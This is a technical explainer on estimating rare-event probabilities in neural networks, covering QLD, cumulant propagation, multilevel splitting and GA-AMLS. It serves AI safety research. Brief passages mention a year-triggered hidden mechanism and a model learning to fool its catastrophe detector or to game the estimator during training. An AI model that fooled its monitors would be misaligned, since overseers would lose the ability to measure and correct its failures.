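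Structural engineers use the same construction to estimate how often a bridge or beam will fail. They convert uncertain loads and material strengths to independent standard normal variables and look for the failing combination closest to the origin, which they call the most probable point. The first-order reliability method replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface through that point. If the point is at distance $\beta$ from the origin, the estimated failure probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $-\beta$. A distance of 5 gives about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

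That estimate can be far too high when many constraints apply at once. Suppose the target wins only if 25 whitened coordinates are all at least 1. The closest such point has all 25 coordinates equal to 1 and is at distance $\sqrt{25} = 5$, so the engineers' formula again gives $3 \times 10^{-7}$. But the chance that 25 independent standard normal variables all exceed 1 is $0.159^{25}$, or about $10^{-20}$. $\Phi(-\beta)$ is always an upper bound for a convex region under a normal distribution, but here it is too high by 13 orders of magnitude. An acceptance region with 48,261 half-spaces in 512 dimensions could easily have this problem.

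Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the main activation method in Wu and Hilton's paper, uses the direction of this vector but does not treat its length as a probability. Wu and Hilton chose the direction after trying several candidates.

### Recombining the parts of activations

Let $d$ be the vector of length 1 that points towards $u^*$. QLD then works as follows.

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and whiten the resulting activations to get $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(n)}$.
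2. Split each one into a part along $d$ and a remainder perpendicular to it: $u^{(i)} = \alpha_i d + b^{(i)}$, where $\alpha_i = u^{(i)} \cdot d$.
3. Combine the first part of every activation with the remainder of every other, which gives $n^2$ synthetic activations $\alpha_i d + b^{(j)}$.
4. Return the fraction of these that fall in the acceptance region:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : \alpha_i d + b^{(j)} \in S_t\big\}\Big| .$$

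Because of the whitening, the two parts are uncorrelated. If they are also independent, a synthetic activation has the same distribution as a real one. A sample of $n = 65{,}536$ activations gives $n^2$, or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones. Wu and Hilton's reference runs use the same number of samples for each pairing of model and distribution. The smallest nonzero estimate is $1/n^2$, or $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, compared with $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for direct sampling. QLD can return a positive estimate even when no recorded input produced the target, though it can still return zero.

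Testing every pair against every rival would take about $2 \times 10^{14}$ checks. The shape of the acceptance region makes this unnecessary. For a fixed remainder $b$, the condition for beating token $i$ is

$$\alpha\,(g_i \cdot d) > c_i - g_i \cdot b ,$$

and $\alpha$ is the only unknown. Say the condition for one rival is $2\alpha > 5$ and the condition for another is $-\alpha > -4$. Then $\alpha$ has to be above 2.5 and below 4. The other rivals may narrow this range or leave it empty, but the accepted values always form a single interval.

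The algorithm therefore sorts the recorded values of $\alpha$ once, computes the interval for each remainder, and finds the interval's two ends in the sorted list by binary search. If 400 values lie between the ends, that remainder contributes 400 accepted pairs. For 65,536 activations, computing the intervals involves about 3 billion inequalities, which is roughly as much work as computing all the logits again. Finding the ends takes another 2 million comparisons. The running time grows almost in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$.

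### How much recombining can gain

QLD beats direct sampling only if both parts help to cause the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three cases, and a short calculation gives the sample sizes. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be independent standard normal variables, where $\beta$ stands for the relevant component of the remainder. The event occurs when $k_1\alpha + k_2\beta > L$, with $k_1^2 + k_2^2 = 1$ and neither weight negative. Its probability is roughly $e^{-L^2/2}$, leaving out factors that vary slowly. The largest of $n$ draws of either variable is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so the best recombined pair reaches about $(k_1 + k_2)\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Setting this equal to $L$ gives the number of samples needed for a positive estimate:

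$$n \approx p^{-1/(k_1 + k_2)^2} .$$

| Split | Event | Samples needed | With $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\alpha > L$ | $p^{-1}$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Even | $(\alpha + \beta)/\sqrt{2} > L$ | $p^{-1/2}$ | 32,000 |
| Uneven | $(2\alpha + \beta)/\sqrt{5} > L$ | $p^{-5/9}$ | 100,000 |

The expected number of accepted pairs is $n^2 p$ in every row, or about 4.3 for 65,536 samples and $p = 10^{-9}$. With no split, though, accepted pairs come in blocks of 65,536, because a value of $\alpha$ above the threshold is accepted with every remainder. About one run in 15,000 contains such a value, and the estimate is then $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, the same as direct sampling would return after a single hit. An uneven split that gives one part twice the weight of the other only triples the number of samples needed at this probability.

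The choice of direction affects which row applies. If only one rival mattered, the acceptance region would be a single half-space, and the shortest accepting vector would be perpendicular to its boundary. Acceptance would then depend only on $\alpha$, and QLD would have no advantage. Its advantage comes from the other rivals, whose inequalities make the accepted interval vary with the remainder.

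### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships between two quantities. Suppose that on 1% of inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both have size 5, with random, independent signs, and that on all other inputs both lie between −1 and 1. They are uncorrelated, because knowing the sign of one doesn't help to predict the sign of the other. If the target wins when both exceed 4, the true probability is a quarter of 1%, or 0.25%. Each variable on its own exceeds 4 on 0.5% of inputs, so recombining them gives an estimate of 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%, which is a hundred times too low.

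QLD's estimate can also be too high. If 1% of inputs have a large $\alpha$ and a small $\beta$, and another 1% have the reverse, the two are never large together and the true probability is zero, but QLD still returns 0.0025%. LayerNorm guarantees some dependence of this kind because it gives every activation the same length before whitening, so when some components are unusually large, the rest have to be smaller in total. Recombined activations do not satisfy this constraint, and QLD tends to overestimate on the benchmark.

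With more samples, QLD's estimate has less random error but converges to the wrong value. Wu and Hilton found that its accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows, as expected if this bias is the main remaining error.

### Estimating without any samples

QLD estimates the distribution of activations only in the last layer, and does so by running the model. One could instead start from the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. Wu's thesis gives an example where this clearly helps. The network takes a standard normal input $x$ and outputs $x - 10$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Sampling can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs 0, but the formula for a normal tail gives the probability of a positive output as $8 \times 10^{-24}$.

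Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, for a much simpler kind of network than a transformer. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on QLD, is a different person.) A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates between multiplying a vector by a weight matrix and applying a simple function to each number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights in their networks are random, as they would be before training. The input is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate one particular network's average output over such inputs.

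Their algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants up to some order $K$. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. Multiplying the activations by a matrix $W$ changes the cumulants by an exact formula. For example, the mean $\mu$ becomes $W\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.

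The ReLU step needs an approximation. For one neuron with a standard normal input, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, but it is no longer normal, and its relationship with other neurons' outputs has no simple form. The algorithm expands the ReLU function as a series of polynomials suited to a normal distribution and drops the later terms. In a random network of width $n$, this adds little error for two different neurons when $n$ is large, because their covariance is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and one other correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

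For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best version reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and an $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

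To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability $p$. They compared their method at $K = 3$ with drawing 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. Sampling does worse than always guessing zero once $p$ falls below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, their method had a relative error of less than 30%. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

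### Why trained transformers are harder

These results depend on the weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but that particular higher-order departures can matter much more in a trained network. Tracking all of them is impractical because at width 512 there are 134 million third-order cumulants and 69 billion fourth-order ones, before allowing for symmetry.

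Working one layer at a time also loses information about how each value was computed. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that can't model the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. If the model failed only when the answers disagreed, this estimator would give a failure rate of 50% for an impossible failure.

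Transformers add further difficulties because attention multiplies activations from different positions together, and the distribution of input text usually has no formula. Wu and colleagues list handling input distributions known only through examples as an open problem, even for MLPs.

ARC proposes to supply the estimator with "advice" that identifies which departures to track, and to update this advice at every training step. The weights are random at the start of training, so the existing method applies. Each step then changes them slightly, and the process that selected the change had access to the information the estimator needs. ARC compares its result for random weights to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. It has also set up a contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants try to predict each neuron's average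 activation from the weights more accurately than by running the network many times. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry that carries an approximate distribution through 32 layers and learns part of the update rule from data.

### Training against an estimate

ARC wants such estimates mainly to use in training. Suppose an event has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and a loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, which may be as much as everything else combined. A training run of ten million examples has only a 1% chance of including the event, so ordinary training will almost certainly not account for it. If the probability can be estimated from the model's weights, and the estimate changes smoothly with them, gradient descent can reduce the estimated probability directly.

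Lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because the model learns only from triggering inputs that the search has found. Training can lower an extrapolated estimate without any triggering inputs, which the Alignment Research Center sees as a potential new way to make rare events less likely. In the earlier example of a margin with mean −12 and standard deviation 2, training that lowers the mean to −13 reduces the estimate from $10^{-9}$ to $4 \times 10^{-11}$, and every ordinary input contributes to the change. But making a token less likely on ordinary inputs may not affect a mechanism triggered only by the year 2032.

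QLD's estimate would need modification before anyone could train on it this way. It is a count of accepted pairs, which stays constant under most tiny changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. The cumulant method gives usable gradients. Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Wu's thesis reports that for small classifiers on an algorithmic task, training on estimates of this general kind often led to higher accuracy than training on the standard loss. Neither experiment tested whether such training can remove a rare failure from a language model.

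Two things could go wrong even with a trained model and a smooth estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could learn to fool it, and the estimate would then be for the wrong event. Training could also lower the estimate without making failures rarer, by violating the estimator's assumptions. Suppose a model fails when two parts of an activation both exceed 4. If each part does so independently on 5% of inputs, the model fails on 0.25% of inputs, and an estimator that assumes independence gets this right. Training could then make each part exceed 4 on only 0.5% of inputs, but with half of those inputs shared. The model would still fail on 0.25% of inputs, while the estimate would fall a hundredfold to 0.0025%.

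## How multilevel splitting turns one small probability into several larger ones

A fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row with probability $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. One can estimate this without a billion attempts by tossing 1,000 coins, keeping the half or so that show heads, copying those sequences until there are 1,000 again, and tossing once more for each copy. After 30 rounds, the product of the fractions that survived each round is close to $2^{-30}$, even though each round only required an event with probability one half. Multilevel splitting applies this procedure to rare events in general.

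### Levels and thresholds

Most rare events do not come in ready-made rounds. Multilevel splitting creates them with a score $h(X)$, a number that rises as a random point $X$ gets closer to the event and reaches zero when the event occurs. For a target token, the margin can serve as the score. Let $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ be a series of rising thresholds. A point above one threshold is also above all the lower ones, so the probability factorises exactly:

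$$p = \Pr[h(X) \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[h(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, h(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If a fraction $s$ of the points above each threshold also reaches the next one, then $p = s^K$ for $K$ levels, so $K = \ln p/\ln s$. With $s = 0.4$, $K$ is 12.6 for $p = 10^{-5}$ and 22.6 for $p = 10^{-9}$. The method therefore needs 13 and 23 levels, and a larger fraction passes the last one. An event 10,000 times rarer needs only ten more levels, whereas direct sampling would need 10,000 times as many samples.

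Nobody knows in advance which thresholds will let 40% through. Adaptive multilevel splitting therefore sets them as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ independent points from the original distribution.
2. Compute every point's score, and set the next threshold at the score that the top fraction $s$ of the population reaches. If this is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Record the fraction of points at or above the threshold.
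4. If the threshold is zero, multiply the recorded fractions together and stop.
5. Otherwise, discard the points below the threshold and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ points again.
6. Move each copy by several steps of MCMC that keep it above the threshold, then return to step 2.

Without step 6, the copies would stay identical, and no score could exceed the highest one in the first draw. The original version of the method did not have this problem. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces that version to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particles passing through matter. A particle that gets halfway through a shield can be copied, and each copy then has its own random collisions, just as each copied sequence of coins gets its own next toss.

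Copying alone was not enough for engineers studying buildings and bridges, because a simulated earthquake and a set of material strengths form one fixed list of numbers, with no later collisions to make the copies differ. Au and Beck solved this by adding MCMC moves, and called the result subset simulation. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) reports that the method has since spread to geotechnical, aerospace, fire and nuclear engineering. Activations are also fixed lists of numbers, so they need MCMC moves too.

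A simple MCMC move proposes a random nearby point $x'$. It rejects $x'$ if its score is below the current threshold $L_k$, and otherwise accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \pi(x')/\pi(x)\}$, where $\pi$ is the density of the original distribution. In the long run, repeating this move samples from the original distribution restricted to points above the threshold. The move requires a formula for $\pi$, at least up to a constant factor. Importance weights are unnecessary because the recorded fractions already account for how rare each level is.

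### The tail of a normal distribution

Take a standard normal variable and the event that it exceeds 6. The probability is $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$, the same as for the earlier margin with mean −12 and standard deviation 2 to exceed zero. The largest of 2,000 direct draws is typically about 3.4, far short of the event. With 40% surviving each level, the thresholds would be close to these:

| Level | Threshold | Probability of exceeding it |
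|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 3.71 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 20 | 5.60 | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 22 | 5.91 | $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 23 | 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The thresholds get closer together because the normal density falls more and more steeply. Suppose a copy is at 5.65 at level 20. The walk rejects a proposed move to 5.55 because it is below the threshold. If the proposed move is to 5.75, the density there is 57% as high, so the walk accepts it 57% of the time. Once the population has spread out above 5.91, about 56% of it is above 6, and the estimate is $0.4^{22} \times 0.56$, or about $10^{-9}$.

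In a similar example, Zuev estimated the probability that the sum of two standard normal variables exceeds 9. He used 1,000 points per level and kept 10% of them each time. After 9,100 samples the estimate was $1.58 \times 10^{-10}$, while the true value is about $10^{-10}$. An error of 58% is large, but direct sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

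### How accurate the product is

If every level used $N$ fresh, independent points, each recorded fraction would have a relative variance of $(1-s)/(sN)$, which is the formula for direct sampling with $s$ in place of $p$. For a product of independent factors, small relative variances add up, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \frac{K(1-s)}{sN}.$$

With $K = 23$, $s = 0.4$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the squared relative error is about 0.017, so the relative error is about 13%. The calculation uses 46,000 points in total. Direct sampling would need about 58 billion for the same error at $p = 10^{-9}$.

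The formula also gives a relative error of about 30% for Zuev's run, so his result was off by two standard errors. The true standard error was probably larger, because MCMC samples are not independent.

Equal survival fractions give the smallest variance for a given number of levels. If $10^{-9}$ is split into factors of one half and $2 \times 10^{-9}$, for example, the second factor is almost as hard to estimate as the original probability. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large populations, setting thresholds from the samples gives estimates as precise as those from the best fixed thresholds.

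A larger $s$ reduces the error but requires more levels. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $N = 2{,}000$, letting 10% survive takes nine levels and gives an error of 20%, while letting 75% survive takes 73 levels and gives an error of 11%. In the extreme case, the algorithm discards only the lowest point in each round, which gives an error of about 10% after some 41,000 rounds. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) found in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that this extreme is the most efficient if one can draw exact samples above any threshold. But the rounds have to run one after another, which is inconvenient for neural networks because they run fastest on large batches.

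Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset also proved that the estimate is unbiased for any population size and any number of points discarded per round. The proof requires that the score have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, and that each replacement be an independent draw from the exact distribution above the threshold. They call the second condition a severe limitation because MCMC meets it only in the limit of infinitely many steps. A finite number of steps introduces bias and correlation.

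For processes that unfold over time, *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau et al., 2015) showed that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of score. This holds because the algorithm can copy a path up to the threshold and simulate the rest with new random numbers. The result does not cover fixed vectors moved by MCMC.

### When the copies stay too similar

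In the normal example, the 800 points that survive the first threshold are copied to make 2,000. This repeats at every level, so even if the moves work perfectly, the population at level 23 descends from only about 70 of the original 2,000 points. This is harmless if each copy moves far enough for its starting position not to matter. If the moves are too short, many of the 2,000 points are near-duplicates, and the variance formula gives too low a value. With the equivalent of 200 independent points per level instead of 2,000, the error in the example would be 42% instead of 13%.

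Longer steps don't necessarily help, because the walk rejects more of them, and a rejected step leaves the copy where it is. Zuev reports that accepting 30% to 50% of proposed steps is a good compromise.

A plain random walk has to take very small steps in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the points come from a standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions, and each proposal adds normal noise to every coordinate. With noise of standard deviation 1, the squared distance from the origin grows by 512 on average, which lowers the density by a factor of about $e^{256}$, so the walk would almost never accept such a step. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it accepts about a quarter of proposals before the threshold rejects any. But the distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so moving one standard deviation in each coordinate takes about 100 accepted steps,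 or 400 proposals. Repeating this for 2,000 copies at 22 levels would take almost 18 million score evaluations.

Subset simulation avoids part of this problem by accepting or rejecting each coordinate's change separately, then checking the score once for the combined result. For standard normal coordinates and noise of standard deviation 1, about 70% of the coordinates change each time. Zuev tested this on a sum of 1,000 independent normal variables, with 3,000 points per level. The estimates remained accurate for probabilities well below $10^{-5}$, where direct sampling with the same number of samples failed. But this test was easy, because the coordinates were independent, as this kind of move requires, and a sum changes smoothly when they change.

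### When the score points the wrong way

Thresholds can remove the points that would have led to most of the failures. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, where failure occurs if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. About 99% of failures come from the first variable, because exceeding 5 is about a hundred times rarer than exceeding 4. But the score rises steeply as the second variable increases from 0 to 2 and slowly after that, while it barely changes with the first variable until that variable reaches 3.5. The point (0, 2) scores −0.3 and the point (3.5, 0) scores −0.5. A threshold between these scores keeps the first point and removes the second, although the first is three standard deviations from failure and the second is only half a standard deviation away.

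In a typical run, the whole population moves towards the rarer kind of failure within two levels, and no points remain near the common kind. The estimate is then about a hundred times too low. Kanjilal and Bect ran the algorithm 10,000 times with 500 points per level. The average estimate was $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$, close to the reference value of $3.19 \times 10^{-5}$, but only because a few very high estimates compensated for the majority, which were far too low. The typical error was a factor of almost 80 and was still a factor of five with 4,000 points per level. As with the six-digit codes in importance sampling, you could not detect the missing region from an ordinary run.

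Losing a region doesn't always spoil the estimate. In another example, failure occurs in four separate regions that are mirror images of one another. The population often ends up in only some of them, but the survival fractions are the same in all four, so the estimate of the total probability is still about right. The samples then give an incomplete picture of how the system fails.

Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the space into sectors around the origin and setting separate thresholds in each, so that no sector loses all its points. In the first example, a good choice of sectors reduced the typical error from a factor of almost 80 to about three, but a poor choice gave no improvement. Choosing well requires some idea of where the failures are, and dividing the space by the sign of every coordinate would create $2^{512}$ sectors in 512 dimensions. Replacing the random walk with importance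 sampling brings a similar risk. Helal and Elvira (2025) point out in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that an existing method of this kind updates a single proposal from its best sample, so it can concentrate on one failure region and miss the others.

Repeating the estimate with a different score can reveal a problem. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found cases where two scores gave confidence intervals that did not overlap. Both estimators were unbiased, but there were too few runs to include the rare large estimates. Disagreement is therefore a warning that an estimate may be wrong, but agreement does not rule out an error, because runs with either score can miss the same region.

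### Image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought multilevel splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They wanted an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given range makes a network fail. Formal verification is impractical for large networks, and when a failing input exists, it doesn't show how common such inputs are. They instead estimated the probability that a random small change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Their score was the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class, so it was positive when the classifier made a mistake.

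The first test used a network small enough for formal verification, with six inputs describing the paths of two cars. Of 500 properties that the network was supposed to satisfy, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting, with 10,000 points and 1,000 MCMC steps per level, found counterexamples to all 172. Direct sampling with ten billion samples found none for eight of these properties. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with direct sampling.

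The other 328 properties had no counterexamples. When the event is impossible, the basic algorithm never stops, because the thresholds keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and return an estimate of exactly zero. This zero is more informative than one from direct sampling, since the minimum can be as low as $e^{-250}$. But it is reliable only if the moves explored each level properly, because a population that misses the failure region can produce the same result.

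On image classifiers, the estimates agreed with direct sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. The rarest events could not be checked this way, and the evidence for those estimates is that they stabilised as the number of MCMC steps increased. Images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixel values, needed 250 steps per level for acceptable accuracy and 1,000 for high accuracy. Small colour photographs, with 3,072 values, needed more. Letting a larger fraction of samples survive each level introduced bias unless there were enough steps, although under the idealised formula it should only reduce the variance.

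Webb and colleagues then followed a digit classifier through training designed to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors under changes of 0.2 became rarer during training, but errors under changes of 0.3 became more common after about 20 passes through the training data. The formal method they used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

They suggested replacing the random walk with moves guided by gradients, which should need fewer steps. Parulekar and Liu later did this for language models. In their tuning runs, the best random walk had about twice the loss of the best gradient-guided walk, even though it took twice as many steps.

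### Why text is harder to move than images

A pixel can change by a thousandth of its range, so one can shrink the steps until the walk accepts enough of them. But the smallest change to a text is one token, and Parulekar and Liu say this discreteness makes the image method difficult to apply directly. Replacing one token out of 33 may change the margin by several points, so when the threshold is high, most replacements will push the text back below it.

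Hashing is the extreme case, where splitting would be no better than guessing. The earlier model misbehaves when a hash begins with 30 zero bits, so a prompt could be scored by the number of leading zeros in its hash. Changing a prompt that has reached 20 zeros would almost always lose them, so the copies would hardly ever move. Ordinary language models are much less erratic, and the product formula also holds for text, so subset simulation over prompts is possible in principle.

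The other obstacle is the amount of computation. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used for the car network, scoring every proposed text would take ten million runs of the model per level, about 150 times as many as the language-model benchmark allows in total. Moving activations instead of text avoids both obstacles.

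## Multilevel splitting in activation space, guided by gradients

Parulekar and Liu's Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) applies multilevel splitting to a model's activations. It takes a model, an input distribution and a target token, and returns an estimate $\hat p$ of how often the model outputs that token. It runs the whole model only at the start, to record a sample of activations, and then moves points in activation space.

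With the published settings, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw 65,536 random inputs, run the model on each, and record the activation just before the final LayerNorm. These are the calibration activations, and the same set serves for every target token.
2. Compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and whiten them. A whitened point $u$ corresponds to the activation $a = \mu + Au$, where $AA^\top = \Sigma$.
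3. Assume a formula $\pi(u)$ for the distribution of whitened activations. This is the fitted activation distribution.
4. Pick 2,000 of the whitened calibration activations at random as the starting population. The points in the population are called particles.
5. Run adaptive multilevel splitting on this population, with the margin as the score. Each new threshold is the 0.6 quantile of the margins, so 40% of the particles survive, and each copy then takes 900 steps of gradient-based MCMC.

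With 2,000 particles, each round of moves involves 1.8 million proposed steps.

Every fraction in the product is positive, so the algorithm cannot return zero. If a token's column in the unembedding matrix is an average of other tokens' columns, its logit can never be the highest. GA-AMLS may then run forever, because its pseudocode lacks the stopping rule that Webb and colleagues use for impossible events. This problem does not arise on the benchmark, where every target token had the highest logit at least a few times in the reference runs.

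### The fitted distribution

The MCMC steps need a formula for the density of activations, and the recorded vectors do not supply one. Parulekar and Liu assume that the 512 whitened coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom:

$$\pi(u) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{512}\left(1 + \frac{u_j^2}{5}\right)^{-3}.$$

A Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like a normal one but has heavier tails, and fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, while the Student-t variable used here does so about once in 500. Only $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the data, so the shape of the curve is the same for every model and input distribution.

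Whitening also makes the space easier for a random walk to explore. In raw activations, a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. If one direction has a standard deviation 100 times that of another, a random walk with steps small enough for the narrow direction takes about $100^2 = 10{,}000$ steps to cross the wide one. Parulekar and Liu confirmed on held-out activations that whitening makes the variances much more equal.

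### Why the activations come from before LayerNorm

LayerNorm's outputs all have the same average and length (apart from any fixed rescaling the model learns), so almost any small step away from one gives a vector that LayerNorm could never produce. Before LayerNorm, a particle can move in any direction.

This choice makes the acceptance region roughly a cone with its tip at zero. With three numbers instead of 512, LayerNorm turns both $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(10, 20, 30)$ into $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. Multiplying an activation by a positive number therefore leaves its margin unchanged, so if an activation is in the acceptance region, so is every other point on the ray from zero through it. The cone is only approximate because LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which matters for activations very close to zero.

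If the logits have no constant offsets, the acceptance region is also convex, as it is after LayerNorm. The regions above the earlier, negative thresholds are cones too, but they are generally not convex. At a threshold of −3, for example, the target's logit may be up to 3 below any rival's. Each rival then excludes only the cone of directions in which its logit exceeds the target's by more than 3, and removing such a cone leaves a region that is not convex. At early levels, the particles may therefore have to go around obstacles that are absent from the final region.

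### The Langevin step

The moves in step 5 use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. Each step combines a drift towards higher density with random noise:

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi .$$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and $\nabla \log \pi(u)$ is the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For the Student-t distribution, its $j$-th component is

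$$-\frac{6u_j}{5 + u_j^2},$$

so no backward pass through the model is necessary. The drift always pulls a coordinate towards zero. The pull is strongest, at 1.34, when the coordinate is about 2.2 from zero, and then it weakens. At a distance of 10 it is only 0.57, whereas under a standard normal distribution it would be 10. A particle that has wandered far out in one coordinate is therefore under little pressure to return.

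With infinitely small steps, this process would sample from $\pi$ in the long run. With steps of practical size it converges to a slightly different distribution, as Srinivasan, Wibisono and Wilson (2024), in *High-accuracy sampling from constrained spaces with the Metropolis-adjusted Preconditioned Langevin Algorithm*, note in their review of earlier work. For a standard normal variable and $h = 0.17$, the long-run variance is 1.09 instead of 1, which makes the probability of exceeding 6 almost five times too high.

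An acceptance step like the one in MHIS removes this error. GA-AMLS first computes the candidate's margin and rejects the candidate if the margin is below the current threshold $L_k$. Otherwise, it accepts with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(u')\,\varphi(u \mid u')}{\pi(u)\,\varphi(u' \mid u)}\right\},$$

where $\varphi(u' \mid u)$, the density of proposing $u'$ from $u$, is normal with centre $u + h\nabla\log\pi(u)$ and variance $2h$ in every coordinate. In the long run, these moves sample from $\pi$ restricted to points above the threshold.

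The algorithm adjusts $h$ during the first 126 steps of each level to bring the acceptance rate close to 57%. After each of these steps, it multiplies $h$ by $\exp(0.1(\bar r - 0.57))$, where $\bar r$ is the measured acceptance rate. If 80% of proposals are accepted, $h$ grows by 2.3%, and if 30% are accepted, it shrinks by 2.7%. The algorithm keeps $h$ fixed for the other 774 steps, because continuing to adjust it based on the particles could change the long-run distribution.

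The 57% figure comes from a theoretical result for high dimensions. *A Brief Review of Optimal Scaling of the Main MCMC Approaches* (2014) credits Roberts and Rosenthal with showing that 57.4% is the most efficient acceptance rate for Langevin steps when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* gives 23.4% as the best rate for a plain random walk and adds that a rate fairly close to the optimum is good enough. The theory assumes smooth densities, but the hard threshold in GA-AMLS cuts the density off abruptly, so the 57% is a rule of thumb there.

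The drift allows much longer steps than a random walk does. For a standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions, with no threshold, an acceptance rate of 57% corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58 in each coordinate. Moving one standard deviation in every coordinate then takes about five proposals, compared with the 400 calculated earlier for a random walk.

### One particle at one level

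Suppose there are only two whitened coordinates, the margin is $2u_1 + u_2 - 7$, and $h = 0.5$, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A particle at $(2, 0)$ has a margin of −3, which is above the new threshold of −3.5, so it survives, and one of its copies starts to move.

The gradient at $(2, 0)$ is $(-1.33, 0)$, so the drift alone would take the copy to $(1.33, 0)$. The margin there is −4.33, which is below the threshold. Say the noise in the first step is $(-0.5, 0.2)$. The candidate is then $(0.83, 0.2)$, with a margin of −5.13, and the algorithm rejects it without calculating anything else.

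In the second step the noise is $(1, 1)$, which gives the candidate $(2.33, 1)$ with a margin of −1.33. This margin is above the threshold, so the algorithm computes the acceptance probability. The density at the candidate is 37% of the density at $(2, 0)$, but a proposal from the candidate back to $(2, 0)$ is 2.27 times as likely as the one just made, so the acceptance probability is $0.37 \times 2.27 = 0.84$. The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.52, which is below 0.84, so it moves the copy.

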